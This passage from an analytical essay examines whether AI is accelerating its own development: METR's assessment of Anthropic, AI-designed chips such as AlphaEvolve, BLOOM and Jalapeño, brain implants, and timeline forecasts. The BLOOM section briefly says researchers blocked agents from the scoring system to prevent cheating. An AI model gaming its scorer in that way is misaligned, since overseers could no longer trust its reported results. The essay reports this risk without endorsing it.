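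METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. But researchers also need chips to run experiments and AI agents. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, for example, progress could speed up without any help from better models. METR had data on these inputs, but Anthropic redacted much of the relevant analysis, so readers can't tell how thoroughly METR ruled out this explanation.

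Adding chips to run more agents is harder to classify. The agents' work counts as AI doing research, and in that sense it belongs in the 80%. But when a company runs ten times as many copies of the same agent, the speedup comes from the extra chips, not from its models becoming better at improving models.

Staff told METR that most of the gain comes from AI assisting people, and that AI working alone still contributes little. This fits the automation index, where Claude helped with nearly everything but did nothing entirely alone. There are some signs that AI's independent contributions will soon matter more.

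#### The redactions

The public cannot check most of these records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what had been removed. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

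McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method. It is weaker for figures such as how Anthropic divides its computing power between training and experiments. Rivals could not learn how to build anything from such figures, and Cunningham and colleagues need them to work out whether the loop could sustain itself.

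Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. The companies it works with do give it access to models, including free use that also supports its own research, so it would lose something if they stopped cooperating. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence before. The result is also less likely to be wishful thinking because, according to thezvi, the team did not expect to find substantial acceleration. The same source says that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

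Even with this access, METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remain unsure how to combine it.

#### Just under two

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report, which METR was able to read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible.

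In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

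METR is right about the wording. Reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a threshold that depends on that difference cannot work as a precise trigger. Anthropic could have said that it did not know whether it had already crossed the threshold.

### Why twice as fast is not self-sustaining

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with no extra people or chips. METR measured how fast capability is growing at a company that is still adding both. Such a company might double its pace once and stay at that pace for years. It might also slow down as soon as it stopped hiring and buying chips.

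METR's figures allow a rough comparison with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a gain in research productivity of about 15% for each ECI point. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times its earlier level, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had brought no clear uplift, scored 16 points below Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's best internal models are presumably stronger than Opus 4.8. Spread over 16 points, a 1.7-fold speedup is a little over 3% per point.

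The real effect on research is probably larger. Part of each year's progress comes from bigger training runs, and those have not been growing any faster, so research must have sped up more than overall progress has. Some work is also duplicated, so doubling research effort less than doubles the pace. But even 6% per point would be far below 15%. It would be close to the 7% that is enough if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list.

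This calculation uses METR's central figures, which are uncertain, and averages over models that helped little and models that helped a lot. It therefore can't rule out that the loop has recently become much stronger. But it shows that one can fully accept METR's finding and still think the loop depends on outside inputs.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. It concluded that more capable models could bring even faster acceleration. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident that it has found them all. METR also presumably assumed that Anthropic would keep buying chips. An estimate of how much progress Anthropic expects with the chips it already has would be more informative, because that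 is the case the condition describes.

Doubling the pace is still a large effect for a technology to have on its own development. If METR is roughly right, AI has already changed how fast Anthropic's models improve, even though, by McCandlish's summary of METR's view, it cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This is close to what one would expect in a transitional stage. Showing that the models are also becoming better at improving AI would require something like a swap test.

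### OpenAI's research intern

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

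An intern who needs help with most half-day jobs can still be very useful, but OpenAI's claim is about what the system can do, and it is based on the company's own measurements. The claim is closer to Anthropic's automation index than to METR's estimate of pace. Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe AI carrying out well-defined research while people choose the direction. Neither company's claim shows how much faster its models are improving as a result.

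### Who gains from a high figure

Both companies sell the systems they measure. When METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest offering ever. Investors may well pay more for a company whose product speeds up its own development, but they could also worry that governments will restrict it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

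These interests can bias figures in either direction, so marking down every company figure would not correct for them. The 12-fold productivity figure from the Slack polls is probably too high, while Anthropic's public estimate in August of a speedup below two may have been too low. It is safer to check how each figure was produced and whether anyone without a stake in it has seen the underlying data.

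Outsiders could learn a lot from a few records that reveal little about training methods. The date when staff first used each internal model would show how far the public record lags behind. A fixed set of tests that the company never sees in advance would make it harder to improve scores without improving the models. Figures for spending on staff, experiments and AI agents would help to distinguish the effect of AI speeding up AI research from that of a larger budget. METR has now seen some of this information at one company. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's, including where the company stands against the thresholds in its safety policy.

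## Redesigning hardware: chips, factories and human bodies

Most of the evidence so far concerns software, but Tegmark's third stage also requires the ability to design one's own hardware. For people that hardware is the body, and for an AI system it is the chips and, because the system also has to replicate, the factories that make them.

By Tegmark's loose standard of design, a pupil who chooses to study French designs some of her software, and an AI system that improves one circuit in its successor's chips designs a little of its successor's hardware. AI has already done this, but people still do most of the work at some steps of making a chip.

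### From a specification to a finished chip

Engineers make a chip in roughly six steps:

1. Architecture: they decide what the chip is for, and how many calculating units, how much memory and which connections it needs.
2. Logic design: they write code that specifies what each part of the chip does on every tick of its clock. Engineers call this register-transfer level (RTL) code.
3. Verification: they run the code in simulation to find mistakes before anyone builds the chip.
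4. Layout: software converts the code into logic gates, then places and wires them so that signals arrive on time. The result is a file with the shapes of every layer.
5. Fabrication: the engineers send this file to a factory, a moment known as tape-out. Over several months, the factory prints the layers onto silicon.
6. Programming: they test the finished chips and write kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on them.

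AI agents have advanced furthest in logic design and verification. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) says this is because the designs and their tests are code, and a simulation quickly shows whether a change works. Layout, by contrast, deals with geometry and physics. A single run of a layout tool can take days or weeks, and the result is usually a trade-off between speed, power and area rather than a pass or fail.

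Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate chip design software, all sell such agents. Synopsys introduced a platform with seven specialised agents in September (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cadence claims to have cut one verification loop from five weeks to under a day. Synopsys' more typical figure is a doubling of speed in getting from a specification to verified code, which takes a team four to six months. That would save two or three months of the 18 to 24 months that a new chip usually takes. Fujitsu, a customer, reports that its engineers are only 10% to 30% more productive at writing RTL code. All these figures come from the vendors or their customers, who measure different things. A Synopsys director told Tom's Hardware that people will remain responsible for the crucial approvals.

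### AlphaEvolve

Google has published an unusually concrete example of AI improving the machinery it depends on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and an evolutionary procedure picks the versions that Gemini should build on next. The agent therefore works only on problems where a computer can score the answer. It produced three results inside Google:

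- In data-centre scheduling, it found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power on average, and had been in use for over a year.
- In training, it found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. This made one important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google checked that the circuit still worked correctly and put the change into an upcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its own AI chip.

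The training result is a small feedback loop, because Gemini shortened the training of Gemini. But if making a kernel 23% faster saves only 1% of the training time, the kernel took up only about a twentieth of that time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving is about three days of normal progress. The effect on engineers' time may matter more, since Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

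A year later the company described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described its circuit design as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". AlphaEvolve optimises parts of hardware whose overall design comes from people, so it falls short of Tegmark's third stage, although Dean's description sounds like it.

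### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Google had made a bolder claim about layout in 2021, four years before AlphaEvolve. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in Nature, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained an AI system to place a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. The system placed the blocks one at a time, then received a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. The researchers reported that, after training on earlier chips, it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

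Other researchers had trouble confirming this. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that commercial software and simulated annealing usually did better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. They also found that Google's code started from positions calculated by a commercial tool, which improved its results. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked at Synopsys, collected these and other criticisms in Communications of the ACM in 2024 and argued that the original claims did not hold up.

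Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had used much less computing power, stopped training too soon and skipped the practice on earlier chips that was central to the method. They also objected that the test chips used outdated manufacturing technology and that Markov's employer sold competing tools. Nature investigated the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

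Google's best argument for AlphaChip is that it uses the method to design its own chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip laid out a growing number of blocks over three TPU generations, with shorter wires than in layouts by Google's engineers. This is good evidence that the layouts work, but weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats older automatic methods, because the comparison is with people. The San Diego test was flawed because it skipped the practice runs, but outsiders cannot repeat it on TPUs, whose designs are secret. A fair test would give every method the same modern, public chip design and the same amount of computing power.

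### AI-led chip design in 2026

The AI systems of 2026 attempt much more than placing blocks. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word requirements document for a simple processor into a finished layout in 12 hours, without help. The agent wrote the logic, built the tests and fixed the faults. The processor, VerCore, runs at 1.48 GHz and performs about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

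No factory has made VerCore. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that its designers tested it only in simulation and that its layout follows an academic model of a manufacturing process. The language models may also have seen similar open-source processors in training. The company's follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), acknowledges that objection and reports that the agent took 80 hours to build something less familiar, an accelerator for a recent method of compressing a language model's working memory. The paper also says that the agent's first version reasoned poorly about architecture and needed a very precise specification.

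*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, describes the best-documented gain. Agents improved BOOM, an open-source processor core that researchers had developed for more than a decade. Each round starts from one of the fastest designs so far. Several agents each study one part of the processor and propose one change. Other agents write the code, repair failures and tune the result. Every few rounds, an agent combines the best ideas from separate lines of designs.

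In less than a month, the agents made the core 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. It completes 85% more instructions per clock cycle, and its clock runs 27% faster. The new core takes up 33% more area, so its performance per unit of area is about 1.76 times as high. Cui and colleagues confirmed the gain in instructions per cycle by running all 30 trillion instructions of the programs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate another.

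Nobody intervened in the design work, but people spent many months building the loop. In its first version, agents targeted the processor's worst bottlenecks, which hardly changed from round to round, so the agents kept looking in the same places. The researchers then assigned them 11 parts of the processor in rotation. When instructions per tick stopped improving, the researchers changed the goal to total running time. They also blocked the agents' access to the scoring system to prevent cheating. People did much the same jobs here as in the software experiments.

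BOOM also had a lot of room to improve. Cui and colleagues compare earlier versions to the processors in cheap phones, and small university teams cannot add all the refinements that chip companies have developed over decades. The agents therefore spent at least some of their effort catching up with industry, which makes their 2.34-fold gain far less surprising than the same gain on Nvidia's newest chip would be.

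*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a less autonomous arrangement. A person set the goals at each stage, suggested directions such as executing several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents wrote, changed and verified all the processor's RTL code. This would be around AL3 or AL4 on the AL0 to AL5 scale.

#### Jalapeño

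OpenAI's Jalapeño is the strongest case of AI helping to design a chip that has been manufactured. It is an inference chip, meaning it runs trained models. OpenAI built it with Broadcom, which designs custom chips for other companies.

AI worked on several parts of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists improvements over human designs of 56% for one kind of multiplier, 21% for a circuit that multiplies and adds short numbers, and 10% for one that accumulates sums. The gains for larger units were smaller. The area of the matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, fell by 10%, and that of another calculating unit by 8%. OpenAI has not said that AI invented the architecture.

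OpenAI (2026) advertised a development time of nine months "from design to production" when it announced its Jalapeño chip in June. Its August post, *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), says nine months from initial design to tape-out, which comes before manufacturing. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) starts the nine months at the first RTL code. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out. Even that is fast, but AI may not be the only reason. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* notes that Broadcom saves time by reusing logic from its other chips.

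OpenAI found that, at peak, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems on three publicly available models, based on the chips' rated power. The engineers also designed the chip to be easy for AI to program. For selected parts of one model, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip isn't designed for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). It could still help OpenAI build better models, because AI agents that write code and run experiments need inference too. If each agent costs less to run, the company can afford more of them.

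| Design | What people supplied | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | A 219-word requirements document | A layout, tested in simulation |
| BLOOM, the improved BOOM | An existing core and the loop for improving it | A full benchmark run on an FPGA |
| Redwood, from Architect Labs | A specification by two architects | Running on an FPGA |
| Jalapeño | The architecture and a team of engineers | Manufactured, with first deployment due by the end of 2026 |

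Architect Labs says that AI developed its Redwood chip almost entirely, in under two weeks. The company also says the chip does 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer, but Tom's Hardware points out that this figure is a projection for a chip that nobody has sent to a factory. In general, the more of the design AI did, the less the result has been tested outside a simulation.

### Three loops of different lengths

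A better chip design helps the next AI model only after a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a report for Forethought. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, so the same factories produce more computing power. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also build more factories, more chip-making machines and the industry that supplies them.

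They expect AI to automate software first, because that work needs no physical labour, then chip technology, and finally production. As with the financial loops, the three loops together might sustain progress even if the software loop alone could not.

Judging by recent projects, the improvement loop is slower for chips than for software, and slower still for factories. A software improvement can reach the next model within weeks or months, depending on the length of the training run. Jalapeño's architecture dates from late 2024 and OpenAI plans to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026, a cycle of about two years. Even if AI had done the nine months of detailed design instantly, the cycle would still have taken about 15 months. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, using machines that other companies already knew how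 to make.

These delays matter a great deal if gains compound. With a reproduction number of 1.5, meaning that each improvement leads to one and a half more, an improvement's effect grows about fivefold in two years if each cycle takes six months, but only 1.5-fold if each cycle takes two years.

AI can shorten some of the waiting. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a company developing chip-making technology, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, several times faster. But building a new factory still involves physical work, such as digging foundations and installing pipes. It also requires permits, thousands of tonnes of equipment and a great deal of electricity, which may require new power lines or generators. Inside a modern chip factory, machines already carry most of the wafers, while technicians maintain the equipment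 and trace faults. Robots might take over more of this work, but people would first have to build them, which also requires factories.

### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argues in Live Science that a system must be able to improve its hardware to improve itself recursively. A 2015 World Economic Forum article made a similar point about RoboCup, a football competition for robots. Teams in its simulated leagues could concentrate on clever cooperation between players, while teams with physical robots had to make the machines work. The article argued that purely virtual AI could therefore advance much faster, but that an advanced robotic species would need a cycle of improvement in both software and hardware.

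Bentley is probably right that software cannot keep improving forever on the same hardware. A fixed set of chips can do only so many calculations, and at some point no algorithm will make better use of them. But software may be able to improve a great deal before it reaches that limit. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, although the computing power used to train them was growing no faster. Human history also offers some evidence against Bentley. In Scientific American's extract from his book, Tegmark credits a series of inventions, from language and writing to the printing press and the internet, with making each later advance easier, while human brains stayed nearly the same. But the press and the internet are also hardware, though outside the head, so the example does not show that software alone is enough.

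The objection also assumes that the AI has to improve its own hardware. At present people do this, by designing and buying more chips every year. As long as they continue, a software loop can run on better hardware without having to create it. This arrangement is typical of a transitional stage, and it falls short of Tegmark's third stage for the reason Bentley gives.

### Brain-computer interfaces

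People have changed their own bodies much less than they have changed their machines' hardware. The most ambitious attempt is the brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into computer commands. In the most capable versions, a surgeon places electrodes in or on the brain areas that control movement or speech. When a paralysed person tries to move her hand, a program trained on her brain signals moves a cursor.

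By the end of 2023, research groups had implanted brain-computer interfaces in fewer than a hundred people. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, operated on its first patient in January 2024 and reported 21 trial participants two years later. By comparison, more than a million people have received cochlear implants.

Researchers measure the data rate of cursor control by asking the user to click on one square in a grid. Picking the right square out of a thousand conveys about 10 bits of information. Neuralink's first patient reached 8 bits per second, by the company's own measurement, which is equivalent to one correct click about every 1.25 seconds on such a grid. That rate is less than a tenth of the 100 bits per second that Vinge had in mind for stroke patients, but it is enough to play chess and browse the web.

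Speech implants have made more striking progress. In 2024, Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer speak intelligibly. His implant turned attempted speech into text at about 32 words a minute, with about 97% of the words correct. Two other teams had reached 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023, but with roughly a quarter of the words wrong. These systems use language models to find the most likely sentence, so progress in AI improves the implants.

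All of these devices restore a lost ability. A healthy person speaks at about 150 words a minute, so she would communicate more slowly through any of them. Better electrodes might not help her much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on the world at about 10 bits per second, whether typing, talking or solving a Rubik's Cube. They predict that a healthy person would be no faster with an implant, because the limit is in the brain, not the fingers.

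No brain-computer interface has yet improved the thinking of healthy people in a trial, and doctors have little reason to risk bleeding or infection by implanting one in a healthy person. The nearest result comes from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded the activity of cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, while the patients remembered pictures correctly. When they later stimulated the region with similar patterns, the patients' memory scores rose by about a third. This suggests that a device could one day support memory, but the experiment was small and many people with epilepsy already have memory problems.

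Brain-computer interfaces therefore leave humans at about 2.1 on Tegmark's scale, as pacemakers and artificial knees do. A device that restores a man's voice may change his life more than a new knee would, but it replaces a lost function rather than improving the brain he was born with.

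## What a transitional stage does to forecasts

Almost all forecasts of how the transitional stage will end are about AI research, because implants have changed healthy people so little. Treating the present as a stage gives forecasters milestones between today's tools and AI that does research on its own. It also complicates extrapolation, because recent progress already includes help from AI, and it adds a new quantity to estimate, the length of the stage.

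### Milestones short of full autonomy

If someone predicts only that superintelligence will arrive in 2034, it may take years to find out whether the prediction is on course. Milestones along the way make it possible to notice sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses several. One comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add two more:

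- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

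It would be hard to tell when an Automated Coder or a SAR had arrived, because the definitions depend on what a company would do if it had to choose, and no company will dismiss its researchers to test that.

These two definitions also compare AI alone with people alone, while real companies have both. In chess, teams of people and computers kept their advantage over computers alone long after a computer beat the world champion. Human researchers could similarly still improve a SAR's results by overruling it, so the arrival of a SAR would not necessarily end the transitional stage. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi expects the gap between these two events to be short, because a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI. That depends on whether the self-improvement loop is strong enough, which the definition of a SAR does not guarantee.

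OpenAI has milestones besides its research intern. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given a released model that rating.

### One doubling, several dates

Once AI speeds up its own development, the time to a milestone depends on both the size of the current speedup and how it changes later. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a milestone is four years away at the old pace of progress.

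| What happens to the pace | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| It stays at the old level | 4 years |
| It doubles now and stays there | 2 years |
| It doubles now and keeps rising smoothly, doubling again each year | about 15 months |
| It doubles now, but a bottleneck returns it to the old level after a year | 3 years |

In the 15-month case, the first year brings about 2.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the remaining progress takes another three months. In all three cases with a speedup, the pace has just doubled, so we can't tell which of them we are in from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled.

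The result also depends on how much distance remains, which nobody knows. If the milestone were ten years away at the old pace, a constant doubled pace would reach it in five years, the rising pace in a little over two, and the pace with a bottleneck in nine. The gap between the fastest and slowest grows from less than two years to nearly seven. Forecasters who agree about everything that has happened so far can therefore still make predictions that differ by years.

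### Counting AI's help twice

The easiest mistake is to multiply a recent trend by the uplift from AI. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives METR's figures for Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. At the recent rate, a milestone 58 points above today's best model would take two years to reach.

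METR's estimates also imply that AI's help makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The gain of 29 points a year already includes that help. Without it, the models would be gaining about 17 points a year. Multiplying 29 by 1.7, which gives 49 points a year and puts the milestone only 14 months away, would therefore count AI's help twice. Only a further increase in that help should shorten the two years. For example, if AI came to speed up progress 2.5-fold, the pace would be 17 × 2.5, or about 43 points a year.

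Extending a straight line through recent scores can also make a forecast too low. It assumes that AI will keep helping with AI development exactly as much as it does now, but better models may help more. To account for this, a forecaster has to estimate how fast AI's help is growing, which is much harder than estimating how large it is.

The choice of trend raises a similar problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast made when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster chose 24 hours because the recent trend might have been faster. In the first half of 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. If the recent trend was steeper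 partly because AI was helping, a forecast based on it already includes some of that help, and a separate allowance for uplift would count that part twice.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, name two further weaknesses of extrapolating time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will steepen, which can change the predicted date enormously.

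They prefer to extrapolate uplift itself. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If AI makes engineers twice as fast today, the remainder is 1. If that remainder doubles every five months, engineers will be five times as fast in ten months and nine times as fast in 15. This method measures AI's contribution directly, which keeps it separate from the general trend. But it depends on knowing the present uplift, and the best available figures are mostly staff estimates of their own productivity.

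### The AI Futures Project moves its dates

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and AI research by 2027. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that he and his co-authors saw no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. They noted in a footnote that their medians, the years by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later than the year in the title.

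In December 2025 the group delayed its forecast date for full automation of coding by three to five years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of this change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The forecasts changed little in August, when Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

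On 10 November 2026 all the authors forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed AI development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for a SAR had been around 2030.

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier. They calculate from it that the speedup due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In 2025, the group had pushed its dates back by years because it lowered its estimate of how much AI helps during the transitional stage. It has now raised that estimate.

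They used several methods to date a SAR. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| What the method extends | Further speedup from automation | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress toward superhuman research taste, in a straight line | Left out | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each automation level | Left out | Late 2027 |
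| The uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Left out | Mid-2028 |
| The group's own model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | Included | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations assume no extra acceleration from automation. Only the full model adds it, which avoids the obvious form of double counting. The full model's forecast date becomes later when it is limited to runs in which AI sped up progress just 1.2-fold in May 2026.

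The methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

The February date is the hardest to believe. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, a speedup of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance, so the runs they kept are among its most extreme. In the median run of those kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Kirgis and colleagues' agents showed much poorer judgement, though they ran on an earlier AI model.

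When a measurement differs this much from a model's prediction, either could be wrong. If the true value is at the low end of METR's range, there is much less reason to move the dates. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, but they say they published quickly, may have made modelling errors and could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

thezvi thinks they moved in the right direction but may have gone too far, and puts a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Later evidence supports some caution. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own research in November, with richer data than METR's report on Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace at which its models were improving. Its staff still found AI very valuable, and many used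 tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day.

OpenAI and Anthropic might really have accelerated by different amounts, or the measure might be too sensitive to a few models. Either way, a forecast for the whole industry should not be based on Anthropic alone.

### Different events and different beliefs

Some apparent disagreements are only about words. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement has not happened. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic uses the term in its strict sense, while Brin was describing researchers and models building the next models together.

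The same problem affects dates. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave odds that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement. OpenAI has set a target for an automated AI researcher. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an internal goal and said the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

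In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts about AGI, which it defined as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also reports estimates from superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. In a 2025 pilot study, METR instead asked experts and superforecasters about the pace of AI progress.

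| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April and May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |
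| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2047 |
| METR's experts | 2025 | Threefold acceleration of AI progress by 2029 | 20% |
| METR's superforecasters | 2025 | Threefold acceleration of AI progress by 2029 | 8% |

OpenAI could meet its target without Clark's event happening in 2028, because an automated researcher might work on problems that people choose. Forecasts of a SAR in 2027 and AGI in 2050 could also both be correct, because AI might master AI research, where computers can check many results, long before it masters law or diplomacy.

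Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI will improve and how far its abilities will spread, so definitions explain only part of the gap between their forecasts. TED-AI is more demanding than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, since it has to beat top experts rather than very good professionals. If TED-AI arrived in 2027, AGI by the institute's definition would have arrived too. Lifland and colleagues consider this about as likely as not, while the median expert expects AGI more than two decades later.

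The 2050 date understates the gap because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly half that, a 40% chance, by 2050.

METR's pilot concerns a different set of facts. Progress could triple in speed while people still choose every project, or AI could take over the research while slow experiments keep the pace from tripling. METR's later estimate for Anthropic makes 20% look rather low, though it covers one company and mainly well-specified tasks.

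Past accuracy gives some guidance about whom to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

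If we stretched OpenAI's target in the same way, the 29 months from October 2025 would become 29 to 87 months, and the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. The calculation is crude because Todd's rule describes promises about the near future.

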